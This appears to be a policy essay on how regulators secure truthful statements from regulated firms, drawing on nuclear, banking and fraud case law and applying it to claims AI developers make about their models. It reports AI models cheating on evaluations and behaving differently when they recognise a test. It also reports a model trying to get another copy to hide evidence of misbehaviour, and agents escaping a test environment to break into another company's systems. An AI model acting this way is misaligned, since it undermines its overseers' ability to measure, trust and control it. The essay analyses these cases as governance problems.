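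A 2001 Danish law protected air traffic controllers from punishment for most incidents they reported and kept the reports confidential, but made it an offence not to report. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, writes in *Just Culture* that reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The increase is too large to dismiss as chance, but the immunity, the confidentiality and the new reporting system arrived together, so their separate effects cannot be determined.

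None of this research examined conversations with on-site regulators. Reporting an incident means filling in a form about a known event, often for a safety team that cannot prosecute anyone. Talking to a resident inspector is quicker and less formal, and people may leave things out without much thought. An ideal study would compare what staff volunteer to inspectors at similar sites with different penalties for honest error. The hospital surveys and the Danish reform both suggest that the effect exists, but without such a study its size is a guess.

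### The argument over California's ban

The same dispute arose over AI in September 2025, when California enacted SB 53, which among other things bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. One critic argued online that the ban rewards companies for avoiding the subject, since a company that never discusses catastrophic risk in interviews or blog posts can't say anything false about it there.

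A defender of the law replied that this would be a serious problem if the ban stood alone, but the law also requires large developers to publish information about how they manage these risks. The defender argued that developers can't comply by saying nothing, so the ban mainly makes their required disclosures more honest. The critic answered that the publication duties don't cover podcasts and blog posts, where developers still have an incentive to say less. Another participant pointed out that companies already had reasons to avoid talking about catastrophic risk.

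The critic is right that the incentive to say less exists, though disclosure duties limit its effects, as the defender argues. The law also excuses good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, which should reassure a careful speaker. A conversation with an inspector inside an AI company would be more like the podcast than the published report, because no rule would specify what an engineer must bring up in casual conversation. If a ban on false statements discourages talk, the loss would probably be greatest in these conversations.

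### Credit for correcting a mistake

Staff have less to fear if they can correct what they said. Prompt correction usually protects a nuclear firm, but only if it comes before the NRC relies on the error or questions it. This works well for formal submissions, because NRC staff may take weeks to review them. A resident inspector may rely on a spoken answer within a minute, by walking past a pump instead of stopping to look at it. The engineer who gave the answer doesn't know whether that has happened, so she can't be sure that correcting it will still protect the firm.

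A firm that finds its mistake late may be tempted to hide it. Suppose admitting the mistake would cost the firm $20,000 in penalties and trouble, while the NRC has a 10% chance of discovering it on its own and would then impose costs of $100,000. Staying quiet costs $10,000 on average, so a firm that cares only about money will stay quiet. If the NRC cut the cost of a late correction to $5,000, the firm would admit the mistake. The NRC could do this by issuing a notice without a fine, or by taking no action over spoken errors even after an inspector has relied on them.

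However, if correcting an inaccurate statement always removed liability for it, a firm could say whatever was convenient and correct it only when an inspector came close to the truth. The NRC avoids this by treating corrections less favourably once it has started asking questions.

### Protecting people who speak

Workers who raise safety concerns also need protection from their employers. In a 1995 notice, the NRC said that when employees believe a colleague has suffered for raising a concern, they may stop raising their own. One dismissal can therefore deprive an inspector of many sources. In 1993 the agency had set up a team to reassess how it protected such workers, and the team's report discussed how licensees could make all employees feel free to speak. Under the policy text that Wright approved, a firm that retaliates normally gets full credit for corrective action only if it compensates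 for the harm to the worker and addresses the wider atmosphere in the workplace.

These protections do little for an engineer who fears being blamed for her own mistake. But a duty to be truthful can protect her from pressure to lie. If her manager wants her to tell the inspector that an untested valve passed, she can reply that doing so would be a federal crime. In this case, fear of liability makes her more candid, and the duty gives her a reason to refuse without accusing the manager of anything.

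### The bank examination privilege

Banking law tries to encourage candour through confidentiality. Under the bank examination privilege, a bank regulator can refuse to hand over certain communications with a bank to people who are suing that bank. In a 1992 case involving the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal appeals court in Washington explained that supervision is informal and more or less continuous, so bankers must be open with examiners and examiners must be frank about their concerns. The court thought both would hold back if their exchanges could easily end up in a lawsuit.

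The privilege covers opinions and recommendations but not purely factual material, and a judge can override it for good cause. The privilege belongs to the regulator, so a banker can't count on secrecy. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve published many of its confidential supervisory documents about the bank. A 2006 law lets banks give examiners documents covered by lawyer-client privilege without losing that privilege against everyone else.

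The privilege addresses the fear that a shareholder's lawyer will read a banker's honest admission. It does not protect the banker from the examiner. If a loan officer lies, the OCC can still refer the matter to prosecutors, and it should be able to. The court's reasoning is plausible, but it rests on judges' understanding of how people behave, not on a comparison of what bankers say with and without the privilege. Confidentiality also makes it harder for outsiders to see whether examiners acted on what they heard.

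### Lawyers and single points of contact

Companies can reduce their own risk by sending every question through a lawyer or a regulatory affairs office. This also helps the regulator in some ways, because someone checks the answer against the records, the company can't easily deny having given it, and the engineer no longer has to worry about misremembering.

Sending answers through a central office also removes much of the value of having an inspector on site. The office may take two days to answer a question the engineer could have answered in ten seconds, and it is likely to leave out her hunch about the bearing. If one office prepares every answer, the inspector can no longer get independent accounts by asking several people. Central review doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since the misleading Davis-Besse letters had all been through it.

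At nuclear plants, a company can't lawfully make a contact office the inspectors' only route to staff, because inspectors have the right to talk to workers privately. The company could instead let engineers answer on the spot, so that inspectors hear their answers before the company has polished them. The office would log the exchanges, check the important answers afterwards and send corrections the same day. An engineer who knows that her manager will read the log may be more guarded, so it should not cover private interviews.

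## When an uncertain technical claim about an AI system is false or material

An inspector can usually check an engineer's claim that a valve passed its test against the record. But a researcher who says that an AI model can't break into a company's computer network may never find out whether she was right, because her team can report only that the model tried and failed. Before an inspector can rely on her statement, or a court can judge it, they have to work out what she was claiming.

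### Four kinds of claim

Suppose an AI company lets its new model attack 40 practice networks, and it gets into none of them. An inspector asks how the tests went, and the researcher makes four claims in reply:

| Kind of claim | What she says | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Measured result | "It got into none of the 40 networks." | The logs show that it got into one, or that the team tested an older model |
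| Inference | "It can't break into a company network." | Somebody gets the model to do it |
| Forecast | "Next year's model won't be able to either." | Next year's model does it; until then, only that she expects the opposite |
| Compliance | "We tested it as our safety framework requires." | The framework required outside testers and the company used none |

The conclusion is much stronger than the test results support. If attempts are independent and equally difficult, a model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would still fail all 40 tests about 13% of the time. An attacker who ran it 100 times would have a better than 99% chance of getting in at least once. "It can't" would then be false, even though the researcher reported the test correctly and had no evidence against her conclusion.

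Nobody can check the forecast today, but it can still misrepresent what she expects, for example if she has told colleagues that the next model will probably succeed.

The compliance claim mixes fact and judgement. A safety framework is a document in which a developer says how it assesses and manages severe risks. If the developer promised to use outside testers, an inspector can find out whether any took part, but if it promised "thorough" testing, honest people could disagree about whether 40 practice networks were enough.

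### Honest opinions and their basis

American courts have often had to decide when an opinion counts as false. In *Virginia Electric & Power Company v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978), the appeal over the North Anna fault, the Fourth Circuit considered two charges about a consultant's opinion. The NRC had cleared the company of both, and the court noted that the opinion was sincere and that the investigations behind it were neither inadequate nor negligent.

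The citizens' group that had reported the fault feared that the NRC was exempting all expert opinion from the law. The judges disagreed because they saw no sign that the agency would clear an applicant who submitted an opinion that nobody genuinely held or disguised a false statement as an opinion. The ruling therefore treated a careful opinion more leniently than VEPCO's honest mistakes about facts. SB 53's good-faith exception is similar.

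The Supreme Court set out a fuller test in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare provided pharmacy services to nursing home residents. Before selling shares, it said in a filing that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought the shares sued. Section 11 of the Securities Act lets investors sue over an untrue statement of a material fact in such a filing, or over an omission that makes it misleading, without proving that anyone meant to deceive them.

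Justice Kagan, writing for the Court, compared "the coffee is hot" with "I think the coffee is hot". If the coffee is cold, the first statement is false, but the second is still true as long as the speaker believed it. An opinion can contain a false statement either because the speaker doesn't hold it or because the speaker supports it with a false fact, such as a claim that the company uses a patented technology when it doesn't.

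A sincere opinion can also mislead by omission. A company that says "We believe our conduct is lawful" implies that it has looked into the question properly, which usually means consulting a lawyer. If it hasn't, or if its lawyers advised the opposite, the statement can mislead investors even though the directors believe it. But the company doesn't have to mention every doubt, such as one junior lawyer's reservations about a practice that six senior lawyers approved.

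Similarly, "We believe the model can't break into a company network" implies that somebody competent tried hard to make it do so. But the example of the junior lawyer needs care here, because if six researchers fail to get the model into a network and a junior colleague succeeds, she has proved the other six wrong. The company would have to disclose her success, even if it could perhaps have left out her doubts.

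Context affects what a listener expects. Kagan wrote that investors don't expect off-the-cuff judgements in a formal filing. An inspector who stops a researcher in the corridor should expect them, so the same words might mislead in a filing but be acceptable in conversation. A precise figure also implies more work than a vague claim. "I believe we have 1.3 million TVs in our warehouse" suggests that somebody has counted them, while "enough to meet demand" does not.

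Omnicare warned that companies would stop offering opinions if they could be sued over the basis for them. The Supreme Court saw no evidence of this and thought companies would keep offering opinions because they want to sell. A researcher speaking to an inspector isn't selling anything, so there is a greater risk that fear of liability will keep the researcher silent.

The *Omnicare* test fits a completeness duty well, because section 11 also covers omissions and requires no intent. The false statements statute does require intent, and after *Thompson* prosecutors might need the statute's bans on fraud and concealment to prosecute someone for an opinion that is misleading but literally true. Justice Scalia, who disagreed with part of Kagan's reasoning in *Omnicare*, would have made investors prove that the speaker meant to deceive them by leaving something out, which is closer to what a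 prosecutor would have to prove.

### A blocked artery and a six-month prognosis

Richard Paulus, a Kentucky cardiologist, read angiograms, which are X-ray images that show how far fatty deposits have narrowed an artery. Under accepted practice, a doctor may insert a stent (a small mesh tube that holds the artery open) without further tests if the blockage is at least 70%. Prosecutors accused Paulus of exaggerating blockages to bill for unnecessary stents. A jury convicted him of fraud and false statements, but the trial judge set the verdict aside because he considered reading an angiogram a matter of opinion.

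In *United States v. Paulus* (2018), the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision. The government's experts accepted that two cardiologists could differ by 10 to 20 percentage points when reading the same angiogram, and Paulus cited studies that found much larger differences. The court nevertheless held that the degree of blockage is a fact, and that a doctor who sees a 30% blockage and writes down 80% has lied rather than made a mistake in reading the image. The difficulty of reading angiograms made it harder to prove that Paulus had lied, but he could still have done so.

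NACDL's *United States v. Paulus*, a defence lawyers' group's brief, had argued that an expert's disagreement alone was not enough to prove a false statement. Later events gave that concern some support. The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Twisted Path to New Trial for Dr. Paulus* reports that Paulus's hospital had audited his angiograms and found a misdiagnosis rate of 7%, while government experts at the trial had put it at nearly 50%. The trial judge had ordered the parties not to tell Paulus about the audit. In 2020 the same three appeals judges overturned the conviction for that reason, but they did not withdraw their view that a blockage is a fact.

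The disputed claims in the Eleventh Circuit case *United States v. AseraCare Inc* (2019) were predictions about how long patients would live. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, pays for hospice care if a doctor judges that the patient probably has six months or less to live. The government's expert reviewed the records of 123 AseraCare patients and disagreed with the company's doctors about their life expectancy. A jury found that AseraCare had submitted false claims for 104 of them. During the case, the expert changed his mind about some of the patients, yet testified that both his old and new opinions were accurate.

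The trial judge concluded that the jury had applied the wrong test, and the appeals court agreed. A sincere and properly formed prognosis is not false just because another doctor reasonably disagrees. It can be false if the doctor never looked at the patient's records, did not believe the prognosis, or reached one no reasonable doctor could have reached.

WLF Legal Pulse (2020) reports that two other appeals courts have since rejected the reasoning in *AseraCare*, which interpreted the False Claims Act, a civil law on false claims for government money. The law firm Akin Gump's guide *When Can Opinions be False and Result in False Claims Act Liability* (2020) finds more agreement on the older common law test. Under that test, an opinion is generally false only if the speaker doesn't believe it, knows facts that rule it out, or knows no facts that would justify it.

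A claim about a model's test score is like a claim about a blockage, because there is a right answer and the logs may show it. A forecast about next year's model is like a prognosis. The claim "The model can't break into a company network" falls between the two. It concerns a model that already exists, and a single success would disprove it, but no test can measure it directly. A court would probably look at how the researcher reached her conclusion, as it would with a prognosis, unless somebody had already shown that the model could break in.

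### Accurate figures in a misleading press release

Scott Harkonen was the chief executive of InterMune, which tested its drug Actimmune on people with a fatal disease that scars the lungs. The Department of Justice, which prosecuted Harkonen, told the Supreme Court in a brief that InterMune had chosen one main measure of success and ten secondary ones before seeing any results, and that the drug failed on all eleven.

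A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the drug does nothing. InterMune had set its limit at 0.05, and the p-value for the main result was 0.52.

Harkonen then had the company's statistician divide the patients by how ill they were and compare the deaths. On the third attempt, which combined mild and moderate cases, six of 126 patients on the drug had died, compared with 21 of 128 on a placebo (p = 0.004). InterMune announced in a press release that Actimmune "Reduces Mortality by 70%" in these patients. The company admitted that the main measure had failed, but did not disclose that the secondary ones had failed too, or that it had chosen this group after seeing the data.

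The number of attempts matters because chance alone will eventually produce a good result. Someone who runs 20 independent tests on a useless drug has a 64% chance of getting at least one p-value below 0.05. One expert compared relying on that result alone to judging a marksman by a hit without knowing how many shots he had taken.

A jury convicted Harkonen of wire fraud, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction in *United States v. W. Harkonen* (2013). A misleading statement can be fraudulent even if it is not literally false. The court stressed that the case concerned how Harkonen had presented the results, not his scientific methods. A former statistician at the company had testified that searching the data after a clinical trial is good science when it suggests ideas for the next one, but that he "winced" at how conclusive the press release sounded. Harkonen had also stopped clinical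 staff from seeing the release before publication, which helped show that he knew it was misleading.

Harkonen's supporters saw a threat to scientific debate. SCOTUSblog's *Harkonen v. United States* (2013) records that he asked the Supreme Court whether a conclusion on which scientists may reasonably disagree can be false or fraudulent, and that the Court declined to hear the case. Schachtman Law's *Further Musings on U.S. v. Harkonen* criticises the prosecution under the heading "Epistemic Crimes". Stanford Law School's *U.S. v. Harkonen* (2013) replied that scientists need not worry much, because a conviction requires a specific intent to deceive or defraud. That requirement protects an honest scientist from conviction, but perhaps not from being charged, since only the trial settles what the scientist intended.

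An AI company could do much the same as Harkonen using only accurate numbers. If it tests a model under 20 settings and gives the inspector only the lowest score, the inspector will think the model is less capable than the company knows it to be.

### Three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that June. It tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task did not allow. On one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how the testers scored these attempts:

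| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, the standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

None of these treatments is obviously right. Counting cheating as failure underestimates the model if it could have completed the task without cheating, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

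Suppose a company with such a model tells an official only that "the standard method gives 11.3 hours". This is a true report of a measurement. Saying "the model's time horizon is 11.3 hours" is worse, because it presents the figure as settled when the testers did not trust it. A prosecutor would still struggle to prove that statement false, since nobody knows the right figure.

Both statements are misleading. The decimal point suggests a precise measurement, and the official is not told about the interval, the cheating or the testers' doubts. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, both made by its rival Anthropic. An official who knew only that figure could reasonably decide that the model needed no special attention.

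Prosecutors would have to prove that the company meant to mislead to establish a violation of the false statements statute, but the company would probably breach a completeness duty even without that intent.

Reporting only the 270 hours would mislead in the other direction. A company might prefer to give investors that figure and regulators the 11.3 hours, but it would then struggle to argue that it sincerely believed both. It has a better defence for the 11.3 hours, because the testers had used the same method before. InterMune had no such defence, since it chose its group of patients after seeing the results.

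A company that reports all three figures can still leave out something material. It should also tell the official that METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. Someone who wants to know whether people can control the model may care more about that than about its time horizon. A complete answer would also include the testers' reassuring view that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones, which they based on OpenAI's other test results and the long-term trend.

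### Weak attempts to draw out a capability

A model may be able to do something that it doesn't do when first asked. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for drawing out such a capability, and a claim that a model "can't" do something is only as reliable as the elicitation behind it. METR believes that testers' prompts and the exact task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided a set-up guide, access to the model's raw written reasoning, and a "railfree" version of the model, apparently one without its usual safeguards. Testers who had only the public version and an ordinary prompt might have gotten different results.

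Suppose a company's team spends one afternoon trying to get its model to break into a practice network, fails, and tells an inspector that the model can't do it. The team believes this, so in *VEPCO*'s terms the opinion is sincere, but the investigation behind it may be inadequate. In *Omnicare*'s terms, the statement is misleading if a reasonable inspector would assume that the team had tried much harder.

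It is difficult to say how hard a team ought to try before claiming that an AI system "can't" do something. *Omnicare* takes account of an industry's customs, so if every AI developer stopped testing after an afternoon, an inspector might have little reason to expect more. Cardiologists had an accepted 70% threshold for a stent and could say roughly how far two readings should differ. AI testing seems to have no equally settled standard for how much effort is enough.

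Weak elicitation can also be deliberate. If a manager stops the work after one afternoon because she thinks the team would probably succeed the next day, she seems to meet the Supreme Court's test for wilful blindness. If she stops it because the team has other work, the company has only made a weak effort and can avoid misleading the inspector by saying "we spent an afternoon on it".

### Models that recognise a test

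Harder elicitation doesn't help much if the model behaves differently whenever it recognises a test. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol showed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR concluded that fewer signs of bad behaviour in future models could be a reason for more concern, since the models might have learned to avoid detection. It also thought that a traditional pre-release evaluation could not settle the question, because that requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

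Suppose a company runs 500 safety tests and the model misbehaves in five of them. In 400 of the tests, its written reasoning mentions that it may be in a test, and it never misbehaves in those. All five failures come from the other 100:

| Tests | Number | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions a test | 400 | 0 | 0% |
| Reasoning does not mention a test | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| All tests | 500 | 5 | 1% |

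A researcher who has seen this table knows that the model's rate of misbehaviour in ordinary use may be closer to 5%. If she says only that "it misbehaved in 1% of our tests", her statement is true but would mislead an inspector who wants to know how the model will treat customers. She is in the same position as the company whose lawyers have told it that its conduct is unlawful. Even 5% could be too low, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

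If nobody at the company has read the model's reasoning, the researcher can say "1%" without knowing of any evidence against it. Whether her answer is misleading depends on whether an inspector would expect a careful company to have checked. That expectation seems reasonable when the company knows that earlier models reasoned about being tested.

### Claims that go out of date

A claim that is wrong now may have been true when it was made. Kagan gave the example of a chief executive who says her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market. Her statement is false if a competitor launched a higher-resolution model the month before, even if she hasn't heard about it, but it was true when she made it if the competitor's launch came a month later.

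This distinction is harder to apply to AI models. Suppose a researcher says in May that a model can't break into a company network, and in June another team gets it to do so. If that team trained the model further or gave it new tools, it tested a different system, and the May claim may have been true. If the team only used a cleverer prompt on the same model, the model already had the capability in May, so the claim was false, although nobody knew. The NRC is lenient if a firm corrects a statement that new information has overtaken. An AI regulator would have to decide whether the same leniency covers an existing capability that nobody had found.

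Comparisons between models go out of date fastest. In 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. The lowest of the three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 was about four times as long. A researcher who said in 2025 that OpenAI's models could not yet complete half of the tasks that take a person a full working day might have been right, but an inspector who relied on her answer in summer 2026 would probably have been wrong.

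If a forecast states its conditions, readers can tell later whether it still applies. The same 2025 evaluation started from an earlier prediction that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create dangers from automated AI research or from models copying themselves out of control. It gave reasons for treating the new model as incremental, including that OpenAI had not made any risky changes to the model's architecture or training incentives. If OpenAI later made such a change, a reader would know that the prediction no longer applied.

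### Which official, deciding what

A false claim about a model is material only if it could influence a decision. In the cases above, the decision was usually obvious. The NRC had to decide whether VEPCO could build its reactors. Writing 80% instead of 30% let Paulus justify a stent he otherwise could not have, while writing 80% instead of 75% would probably have changed nothing. Harkonen's press release was aimed at doctors and patients, and the Ninth Circuit thought it was enough that the release could influence some of them, even if it did not mislead others.

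No federal agency licenses AI models, so it is often unclear what an official would have done differently with the right information. Suppose a company reports GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon of 11.3 hours and leaves out everything else about the model, including how often it cheats. If an on-site inspector is choosing which model to examine next, the omission is material, because a model that cheats this often would be an obvious choice. If a government office is deciding whether to buy the model for coding, the cheating matters, but the exact time horizon may not. If an official is collecting figures for a general report, a prosecutor would have to identify a decision that the missing information could have influenced, and the company would argue that there wasn't one.

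A company that is unsure what is material may disclose too much or too little. It may send the official every test result in case one matters, or argue that nothing is material because no decision is pending. A court can't easily tell which approach is right until something has gone wrong, and by then almost any omitted fact may look important.

A fixed threshold would make materiality easier to judge. Suppose a law required extra security for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. Omitting the 71-hour estimate would clearly be material, since it is above the threshold and the 11.3-hour estimate is below it. Reporting 11.3 hours when the correct result was nine would not be material, unless the official also needed the figure for something else. But the law would have to specify how to score cheating, or a developer could choose the scoring method that kept its model below 40 hours.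 It would also need tests that are reliable near the threshold, and 270 hours was well beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has a "Critical" threshold for AI systems that improve themselves. METR did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol had reached it. Because METR is a private body and the threshold is OpenAI's own, a false figure that influenced METR's view would not be material under the false statements statute unless it could also influence a federal decision. The time horizon also played little part in METR's conclusion, because METR trusted none of the three figures.

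Where no licence or threshold applies, a rule could list the decisions an inspector has to make, such as whether to ask for another test, read the logs or alert her superiors. Information would then be material if a reasonable inspector should consider it in making one of those decisions. This is close to the test in the North Anna case.

### A statement that an inspector can check

Many of these problems arise because a short answer hides how the speaker reached it. A company could give its important claims in a standard form with six parts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it might look like this:

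| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The time horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, about 71 if testers discard it and over 270 if it counts as success |
| Method | METR's Time Horizon 1.1 set of software tasks |
| Effort | Testers used the final model and a "railfree" version, with access to the raw reasoning and OpenAI's set-up guide |
| Known limits | Frequent cheating; too little data on long tasks once testers discard it; signs that the model reasons about the test environment |
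| Confidence | 95% intervals of 5 to 40 hours and 13 to 11,400 hours for the first two figures; the testers consider none of the three robust |
| Date | June 2026 |

A company filling in the form for its own tests should add the number of attempts at each task, the staff time and the computing budget. It should also say how many other analyses it ran, a disclosure that would have exposed InterMune's third attempt.

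The form turns much of an uncertain opinion into factual claims that an inspector can check. She may be unable to tell whether a model could break into a network, but she can check whether two people spent a week trying. If they spent only an afternoon, the entry for effort is false, and the company can't defend it as a matter of opinion. Similarly, she can check the entry for known limits by searching internal messages for problems that staff discussed but left out of the form.

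Stated confidence is harder to verify from a single claim than from a long record. A researcher who is rightly 90% sure of a forecast will still be wrong one time in ten, so one failure doesn't show that the confidence was misplaced. But suppose a company gives 90% confidence to each of 20 forecasts and eight turn out wrong. If the forecasts were independent and 90% was the right level of confidence, the chance of eight or more failures would be less than one in 2,000. Either the company is bad at judging its own certainty or it has been overstating it.

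For this kind of check, the inspector should use all the claims or a random sample. A regulator who picks only the most suspicious claims will make a company look worse than it is. In the Paulus case, the hospital's audit and the government's experts found very different error rates.

A researcher who is asked in a corridor can cover most of the six headings in two sentences: "In May, two of us spent a week testing the model on 40 practice networks with the standard tools, and it broke into none of them. I think there's a 70% chance that a better team would fail too, but we never tried training the model for the task." The inspector can check the May logs that afternoon, and she knows to ask next for an experiment that includes this training.

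## What AI developers already owe to authorities and evaluators

AI companies in the United States don't have resident government inspectors, but their staff talk to federal model testers, state investigators and private evaluators. Different laws apply to each of these conversations. A researcher who lies to a federal tester about her company's model may go to prison, while telling the same lie to a private evaluator is probably not a crime.

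### California's ban on misleading statements

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not say anything materially false or misleading about the catastrophic risks its frontier models pose or how it manages those risks. A large developer must also publish a safety framework, comply with it, and not mislead anyone about whether it has done so.

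Catastrophic risk here means only the risk of a single incident that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The ban could therefore cover a claim that a model can't break into company networks, but it usually wouldn't cover an inflated claim about how well the model writes code.

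SB 53's good-faith exception applies only if the developer made the statement honestly and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. A team that tests a model for one afternoon and sincerely says the model can't break into a network meets the first condition but perhaps not the second. SB 53 is therefore stricter than the federal false statements statute, which punishes only knowing lies, and less strict than the nuclear completeness rule, which a firm can breach through a reasonable mistake.

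The ban covers misleading statements as well as false ones, so a developer can also breach it by giving a true figure that misleads, but not by staying silent.

SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk doesn't specify an audience, so it seems to cover a briefing for a private evaluator as well as a blog post. But it binds the developer and not its employees, and the Act doesn't explain when an engineer's remark counts as the company's statement. A court would probably attribute a prepared briefing to the company, but it might hesitate over an engineer's casual remark.

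SB 53's maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, and only California's Attorney General can sue for it. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers. The penalty applies only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must not mislead people about catastrophic risk either, but the law sets no fine if they do.

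Earlier drafts of the bill were stricter. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators addressed opponents' concerns by cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million, adding the good-faith exception and dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

### Reports to the Office of Emergency Services

Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the Office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule.

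The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is injured, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Developers may therefore not have to report an AI agent that escapes its test environment and breaks into another company's servers. Legislators narrowed some of these categories during drafting to incidents that had caused harm.

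Under SB 53, a developer that learns more after reporting an incident "may file an amended report", but the Act doesn't expressly require it to. The Act also doesn't give the Office a right to enter a company's premises or question its staff, so the Office depends on what the developer writes and any reports from the public. Developers' reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office does not have to publish its first anonymised summary of incidents until 2027.

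SB 53 also says little about keeping records. If a developer redacts a document it must publish, it must keep the full version for five years. The law imposes no general duty to preserve test transcripts or training logs.

### Whom employees can safely tell

SB 53 protects a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This includes a researcher who runs safety tests, but probably not a colleague in sales who overhears her. California's general whistleblower law may still protect the colleague if he reports a breach of the law.

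A developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting what she has reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a breach of the Act. It also may not use a contract or policy to stop her from reporting it. These protections cover reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, anyone with authority over her, and covered colleagues with the power to investigate or fix the problem. If she sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

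A private evaluator working inside the company is not on that list. A researcher who takes her concern to one may therefore lack the protection she would have had by calling the Attorney General. Legislators also removed contractors from the whistleblower provisions, so an evaluator the company hires probably isn't protected herself.

Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give monthly updates to the person who raised the concern and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, except with any officer or director accused in the report.

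### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex that February. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as "high". The Midas Project said the framework required special safeguards at that level against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

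OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. OpenAI also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the wording in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

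The dispute involves two possible violations: failing to comply with the framework and misleading people about compliance. The good-faith exception applies only to statements. If OpenAI honestly and reasonably misread its own framework, that would excuse a claim that it had complied, but not the release of a model without a safeguard the framework required. A court would have to decide what the framework meant, and might consider whether OpenAI adopted its interpretation before the release or only when it needed one.

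OpenAI said the model "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. It also acknowledged having no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI therefore couldn't prove the model lacked it, especially since a less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI's statement about test results is easier to defend than a claim that the model lacks this ability, but its decision to leave out the safeguards depended on the broader claim.

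The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. The complaint does not seem to have led to a public enforcement case, so nobody knows how a court would interpret these provisions.

### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The attack led to California's first major case against a frontier developer over the conduct of its agents. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. The California Attorney General's Office announced the subpoena in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) and said that the state was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

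California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public its experiments were under strict control and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI said it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. If the state can prove that OpenAI gave those assurances, it can check them against monitoring records, so this part of the case depends less on expert judgement than the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex does.

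According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the suit claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated the Unfair Competition Law, an older statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Neither is a direct claim under SB 53, though a breach of SB 53 could count as an unlawful practice. The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so a defendant would need 400 violations to reach the $1 million maximum for a single breach of SB 53. California courts have sometimes counted a separate violation for each person misled, so penalties under the older law could quickly exceed that amount.

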